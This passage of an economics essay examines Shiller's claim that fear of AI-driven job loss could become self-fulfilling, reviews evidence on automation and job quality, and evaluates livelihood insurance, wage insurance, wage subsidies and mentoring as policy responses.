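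It is also uncertain whether Americans are frightened enough to spend less. In a Quinnipiac poll in March 2026, 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent a year earlier. Only 30 percent were worried about their own jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The second figure probably matters more for Shiller's mechanism, because people save when they think their own pay is at risk. In a hypothetical case, if 30 percent of households, with average spending, cut it by 5 percent, total spending would fall by 1.5 percent. If 70 percent did so, it would fall by 3.5 percent.

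Shiller thinks the fear that AI will take jobs is warranted but should be tempered, according to Cirrone (2026) in *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy*. He blames the leaders of AI companies for much of the fear and appeals to them to stop stoking it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI had predicted that it would automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Both later softened their timelines.

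The argument has changed a good deal since 2019. The earlier paper treats fear of machines as a sign that people need meaning in their work and calls for policy to respond to that need, while the essay treats the fear as a threat to demand and calls for people to stop spreading it. These aims can conflict. If executives talked more cheerfully, a worried paralegal might buy a car, but her work would be no more interesting, and she might have had good reason to worry.

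### The case for worrying

Many economists want more preparation for AI rather than more reassurance about it. In July 2026 hundreds of them called for immediate action on its possible economic effects, ABC News reported in *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact, job displacement* (2026). Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, warned in November that unrealistic denials of the risks could stop people from facing them honestly. In his essay *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did in his time. The estimate is his own judgment, which he presents as not obviously wrong.

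The employment figures partly support each side. Roytburg cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found no significant change in the mix of occupations among the jobs most exposed to AI since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen also reported no widespread displacement, but they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers.

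The two findings are compatible. In an occupation with 100 workers, 10 of them under 26, the young group could shrink by about a fifth, to 8, while employers took on two older workers. The occupation would still have 100 people, so a study of the occupational mix would show no change, even though it employed two fewer young people.

Shiller's mechanism does not explain this pattern well. If frightened consumers were spending less, the losses should appear wherever people cut back, in restaurants and car dealerships as much as in software. A gap concentrated among young workers in jobs exposed to AI looks more like the effect of AI itself. It could also come from employers who have stopped hiring juniors because they have heard that AI will soon do junior work. A narrative would then be changing the economy, but through employers' expectations rather than consumers' fear. To separate these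 two explanations, researchers would need to know whether the firms that stopped hiring were already using AI for the work.

Job counts may miss much of the change. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, raises the possibility that AI will take over many tasks within jobs without eliminating the jobs. A junior analyst who only checked the footnotes in AI-written reports would be in the same position as the machinist who watches her machine, and all of these studies would count the analyst as employed.

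## Whether jobs get worse, and the policies Shiller proposed

Shiller did not measure job quality, but other researchers have asked workers about it in industries that use robots and offices that use AI. Most of the effects they find are small on average and vary a lot between workers.

### Robots in European industry

*Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) comes closest to testing Shiller's fear. It combines surveys of about 26,000 workers in 20 European countries, from 2010, 2015 and 2021, with data on the number of industrial robots added in each of 14 industries. Two of its measures, meaningfulness and autonomy, match items on Shiller's list. For meaningfulness, workers reported how often they felt that they had done their work well and that it was useful. For autonomy, they reported whether they could choose or change the order of their tasks,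 their methods and their speed.

A simple comparison could mislead, because an industry in trouble might buy robots and also become a worse place to work. The researchers therefore predicted each industry's robot purchases from the same industry's purchases in the other countries, and used only the predicted part. Trouble at Spanish carmakers should not affect how many robots Swedish carmakers buy, but the method does not help if the trouble hits carmakers everywhere.

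Nikolova and colleagues estimate that doubling robotization lowers meaningfulness by 0.9 percent and autonomy by 1 percent. That is about half a point on scales with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, which few workers would notice. They also calculate that meaningfulness would fall by 6.8 percent if the food industry went from 74 robots per 10,000 workers to the car industry's 629. But they got that figure by multiplying 0.9 by 7.5, and their measure of robotization behaves much like a logarithm, so each doubling should have about the same effect. Going from 74 to 629 takes about three doublings, which would lower meaningfulness by a little under 3 percent.

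The effects also varied widely around the average. Only people with repetitive tasks lost autonomy, while people who worked with computers, which the researchers take as a sign of controlling the technology, did not. This fits Braverman's argument that a machinist's job depends on who writes the program. In the 2021 survey, robots even seemed to increase autonomy, but this may only reflect who answered the phone survey during the pandemic, since 54 percent of that year's sample had tertiary education, compared with roughly 30 percent in the earlier surveys.

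Nikolova and colleagues also describe a hospital pharmacy studied by Barrett and colleagues in 2012, where a robot began dispensing drugs. The pharmacists gained time to counsel patients. The assistants, who had known where every medicine belonged, now loaded packets into the robot, which determined where each one went. The technicians gained status because the robot often broke down and only they had permission to fix it, even when the assistants knew how. A survey of the whole pharmacy might have found no average change in job quality, even though the assistants' jobs had got worse.

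Two studies bear on whether fear itself makes work worse. Schwabe and Castellacci found that robots made Norwegian workers more afraid of being replaced, and that this fear lowered their job satisfaction. Gorny and Woodard, using American and European data, found that people in jobs that machines could do were less satisfied because the work was monotonous and felt meaningless, not because they feared losing their jobs.

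### AI in offices and clinics

There is less evidence on AI, and some of it is encouraging. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8 percent on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The time they saved was almost uncorrelated with changes in how much they produced. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly kept the time as leisure on the job.

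Workers who saved more time also reported a larger improvement in job satisfaction. The difference is small, about 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to +5 for saving 3.8 percent of working time. The improvement may not last, because employers who notice the spare time can raise their targets.

Suh and Oh also asked whether each task gave people a sense of fulfillment or achievement. Their model of a worker's well-being includes consumption, leisure and a third term, M, which adds up the hours spent on each task, weighted by how fulfilling the task is. M serves much the same purpose as Q, the job-quality term missing from the standard model.

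Suppose a clerk spends 20 hours a week writing reports, which she finds fulfilling, and 20 hours filing. Writing gets a weight of 1 and filing a weight of 0, so her M is 20. If AI halves the time filing takes and she spends the other 10 hours on reports, M rises to 30. If AI instead halves the time writing takes and she has to spend those hours filing, M falls to 10, even though her pay and hours haven't changed. In the survey, the share of time workers spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others. Workers estimated these changes themselves, and people don't always remember accurately how long a task took before they had AI.

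*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, however, reports that among more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, those with more exposure to AI at work had slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. This is only a correlation, and the measure of exposure covers AI systems, algorithms that allocate work and automated tracking, which could affect employees quite differently.

AI may also leave people less able to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors who looked for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. The study included only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection,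 and the doctors did not find significantly fewer adenomas per colonoscopy. An earlier randomized trial found that this kind of assistance did not improve detection, which makes it harder to see why doctors would depend on it. If the decline is real, the doctors lost some of their power to act independently, perhaps without noticing.

### After the call center

None of these surveys tracks people who lose one job and find a worse one, the case Shiller thought economists had neglected. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, has figures on where call center workers go. Worldwide, call center employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak and has fallen year over year for eight straight quarters.

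In the middle-income countries that the workforce data firm examined, half of those who move take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent move to technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher.

This is good evidence that many people leaving call centers move to lower-paid work, but weaker evidence that AI is responsible. Call centers have always had high turnover, so it would help to know whether people who left before 2023 did any better. The figures also measure pay, not job quality. Someone who trades night shifts and angry callers for a quiet office may find a small pay cut worthwhile.

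Outsourcing is still expanding in the Philippines, where it employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, J.C. Punongbayan writes in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That total includes information technology and other business services, so it can grow while call centers elsewhere decline. Punongbayan sees the challenge as providing more entry-level opportunities. According to Revelio Labs, call centers have been one of the most reliable ways into formal office work in poorer countries. If they stop hiring, the work open to school leavers gets worse, even though those school leavers have never lost a job.

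### Aid that looks earned

Shiller writes that some redistribution looks like charity or a bailout. Taxpayers who worked hard for their money may resent it as unjust, and recipients may feel ashamed of living off the government. He therefore wants governments to choose policies partly by the stories people will tell about them.

Shiller's main example is Social Security, the American public pension and disability program. He considers it largely a way to tax the rich and pay the poor, but Americans object to it far less than to other redistribution. Workers see a Federal Insurance Contributions Act deduction on each paycheck and feel that they are buying their own pensions, although the purchase is compulsory and a bad deal for people with high incomes.

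President Roosevelt defended the payroll contributions on these grounds in 1941, saying they gave contributors a legal, moral and political right to their benefits, so that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the program. But in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court held that paying in does not give a worker a property right to benefits, and that Congress may change them. Politically, Roosevelt was mostly right, although Congress reduced future benefits in 1983 by raising the retirement age.

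Shiller gives the New Deal as a second example, because the name made redistribution sound like a business deal. The name can also suggest a new hand of cards, which players are dealt without having earned it.

Shiller proposed inequality insurance in his 2003 book *The New Financial Order*. People would pay premiums now for protection against much worse inequality in later decades. In the 2003 version, the government would write tax law so that taxes on high incomes rose automatically if inequality did. By 2019 Shiller thought the name was a mistake because "inequality" makes the policy sound like charity for losers. He suggested "human capital insurance" or "Social Security Part B" instead.

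People can agree on this kind of insurance most easily before they know who will need it. In 2003, a lawyer and a programmer might both have thought they could lose out because of technology. Someone who owns a large stake in an AI company in 2026 has a fairly good idea that she would pay in more than she got back, and will probably see the premium as a tax.

Shiller contrasts insurance with direct redistribution, but the earlier writers he mentions had also considered stigma. Paine presented his payments as a right, and Theobald called his basic income a "Due Income", which suggests that society owes it. Both plans pay people whether or not they work, so they would help someone refuse a degrading job. Livelihood insurance would also help, but only people who had bought a policy and whose occupation had declined.

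In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith proposed a tax system that automatically gave public authorities a share of rising incomes. Shiller quotes him as wanting to distribute the money "in accordance with relative need" and treats this as redistribution between people. Galbraith's next sentence is about schools and roads, which he thought got too little money compared with cars and television sets. He was mainly comparing the needs for different goods, and people can use a public road without feeling that they are accepting charity.

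### Livelihood insurance

Shiller develops livelihood insurance further than his other proposals. A worker would buy a long-term private policy that pays out if an index of incomes in her occupation falls. If a paralegal insures half of her $60,000 income and the index falls from 100 to 80, the policy pays her 20 percent of $30,000, or $6,000 a year, whatever happens to her own pay. The figures in the table are invented and leave out the premium.

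| What happens to the paralegal | Index | Her pay | Payout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her pay falls along with everyone's | 80 | $48,000 | $6,000 | $54,000 |
| Her pay holds up while others' falls | 80 | $60,000 | $6,000 | $66,000 |
| She loses her job in the decline | 80 | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Her firm closes but the occupation does well | 100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| She now only checks documents written by AI | 100 | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |

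Because the payout depends on an index and not on her own earnings, a worker doesn't get a larger payout by earning less. If she works less hard and makes $40,000 instead of $48,000, she still gets $6,000, so she bears the whole $8,000 loss. A policy that covered half of her own loss would pay her $4,000 of it. The drawback of an index is that it can fail to reflect her own losses, as it does when her firm closes.

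The last row is a problem for Shiller's claim that the insurance would protect people against technology reducing the "remuneration and quality of jobs". A payout that depends on incomes cannot protect them against a fall in job quality. If employers had to pay more to get people to do the duller work, the index would even rise.

A badly designed index could also rise while an occupation was collapsing. If five junior paralegals earn $40,000 each and five seniors earn $80,000 each, their average income is $60,000. If AI then replaces all the juniors, the average for those still employed rises to $80,000. Shiller and Ryan Schneider had worked on this sort of problem in the 1990s, building indices from repeated observations of the same people. Such an index would reflect the juniors' lost pay, but it would need good records of people who had left the occupation.

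In a newspaper column, Shiller (2006) argued that the price of the insurance would warn workers before their jobs disappeared. The market would set higher premiums for occupations threatened by outsourcing or new technology. If an insurer thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance of paying out $6,000 next year, it must charge at least $600, and if the chance is 1 in 2, at least $3,000. A student choosing a career could act on that warning, but a 55-year-old paralegal could do little except pay the higher premium or go without insurance. A long-term policy with a fixed premium would protect her if she had bought it early enough.

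People have hardly been able to buy such policies. In a March 2016 column, quoted by the economics blogger himaginary, Shiller acknowledged that private livelihood insurance was "not common today, if it exists at all", and hoped that government wage insurance might clear the way for it. *Toward Livelihood Insurance*, a law article, considers how the government might help create a market for this insurance. Its example is the coronavirus pandemic, when the insurance could have paid restaurant workers based on how restaurant workers in general had fared. The government could not measure individual losses accurately, so it sent money to taxpayers broadly, including many who had lost nothing.

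The pandemic suits an index unusually well because it closed most restaurants at once. AI may affect two paralegals in the same city differently, depending on what their firms buy. It could also hit many office occupations in the same few years, so an insurer would face claims from paralegals, translators and bookkeepers at once. The insurer could partly offset this risk by owning shares in companies that profit from automation, if it chose the right ones.

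An intertemporal market is one where people trade now on what will happen later. Carbonero and colleagues cite Shiller's paper in *Anxiety, Expectations Stabilization and Intertemporal Markets* (2021). The citation suggests that at least some of his readers saw missing markets as part of the problem. A private market also has to deal with buyers who know more than the seller. An index helps because a paralegal who knows her firm is about to replace her gains little from that knowledge unless other firms are doing the same.

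### Wage insurance and wage subsidies

Wage insurance, a simpler policy that governments have tried, pays people who lose a job and take another at lower pay. An American program for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 would get $5,000 a year.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive, in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), compared people just old enough to qualify for wage insurance with people slightly too young. Those who qualified were more likely to be working soon afterward and earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they spent less time without a job. The researchers estimate that the program paid for itself. A Canadian experiment in the 1990s, which covered three-quarters of the loss in earnings, had a much smaller effect on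 how quickly people found work.

The American result is encouraging on unemployment, but less clearly so on Shiller's concern that jobs get worse, because wage insurance works partly by making people willing to accept a lower-paid job sooner. A machinist who takes a packing job after one month instead of six has still lost her trade, even though she has more money.

In *Rewarding Work*, the economist Edmund Phelps proposed raising low pay directly by subsidizing employers of low-productivity workers. If an hour of someone's work is worth $10 to an employer and the government adds $4, competition between employers should push the wage toward $14. The worker would see $14 on her payslip and receive nothing that looks like welfare. Shiller approves, and remarks that the subsidy does make the work highly valued in the market.

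The market still values the work at $10, and the taxpayer adds the rest. The work seems to be worth more only if the worker doesn't think about the subsidy, whereas Social Security gets its legitimacy from a contribution that workers can see. Phelps argues more convincingly that, for most people, even unstimulating work is more interesting and satisfying than never getting out of the house. That is a reason to prefer a dull job to no job, but the subsidy doesn't make the job less dull. By making dull labor cheaper, it might even encourage employers to keep more of it.

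Shiller's last proposal is mentoring, which he thinks can help young people see their lives as a contribution to society that machines might never entirely replace. He also hopes it would protect their self-esteem if they took career risks and later needed help. His source on mentoring, Helen Colley's *Mentoring for Social Inclusion* (2003), is largely a criticism of programs that try to reshape disadvantaged young people to suit employers. Better evidence comes from a randomized trial in Germany, in which Resnjanskij and colleagues found that university-student mentors improved the job prospects of teenagers from the most disadvantaged families, though mentoring does not affect how many better jobs there are.

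### What a new name can do

Shiller argues that describing aid as insurance affects whether voters keep supporting it and whether people can accept it without losing their self-respect. The description does not make the aid cheaper or anyone's work more interesting.

On the first point, Social Security is weaker evidence than Shiller suggests. Nearly everyone expects to grow old and collect it, and old people vote. Unemployment insurance also has "insurance" in its name, but several American states cut the number of weeks it pays after the Great Recession, and people who claim it still face suspicion. The insurance label may help only when most voters expect to benefit.

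The second point has stronger evidence. Shiller notes that retired people can go for decades without a job and feel no shame, because society has a respectable story about retirement. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, tested a similar idea with German survey data. They found that unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, even though they had no job before or after. As pensioners, they were no longer expected to work.

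This helps someone who has left work, but the machinist who watches her machine still has a job at full pay, so she would not claim any of these benefits. Her problem is that someone else writes the program. Nikolova and colleagues suggest that works councils and trade unions could give workers a say in how firms introduce machines and redesign jobs. They did not test whether this works, but the idea is to change the job itself, and Shiller proposes nothing like it in his paper.
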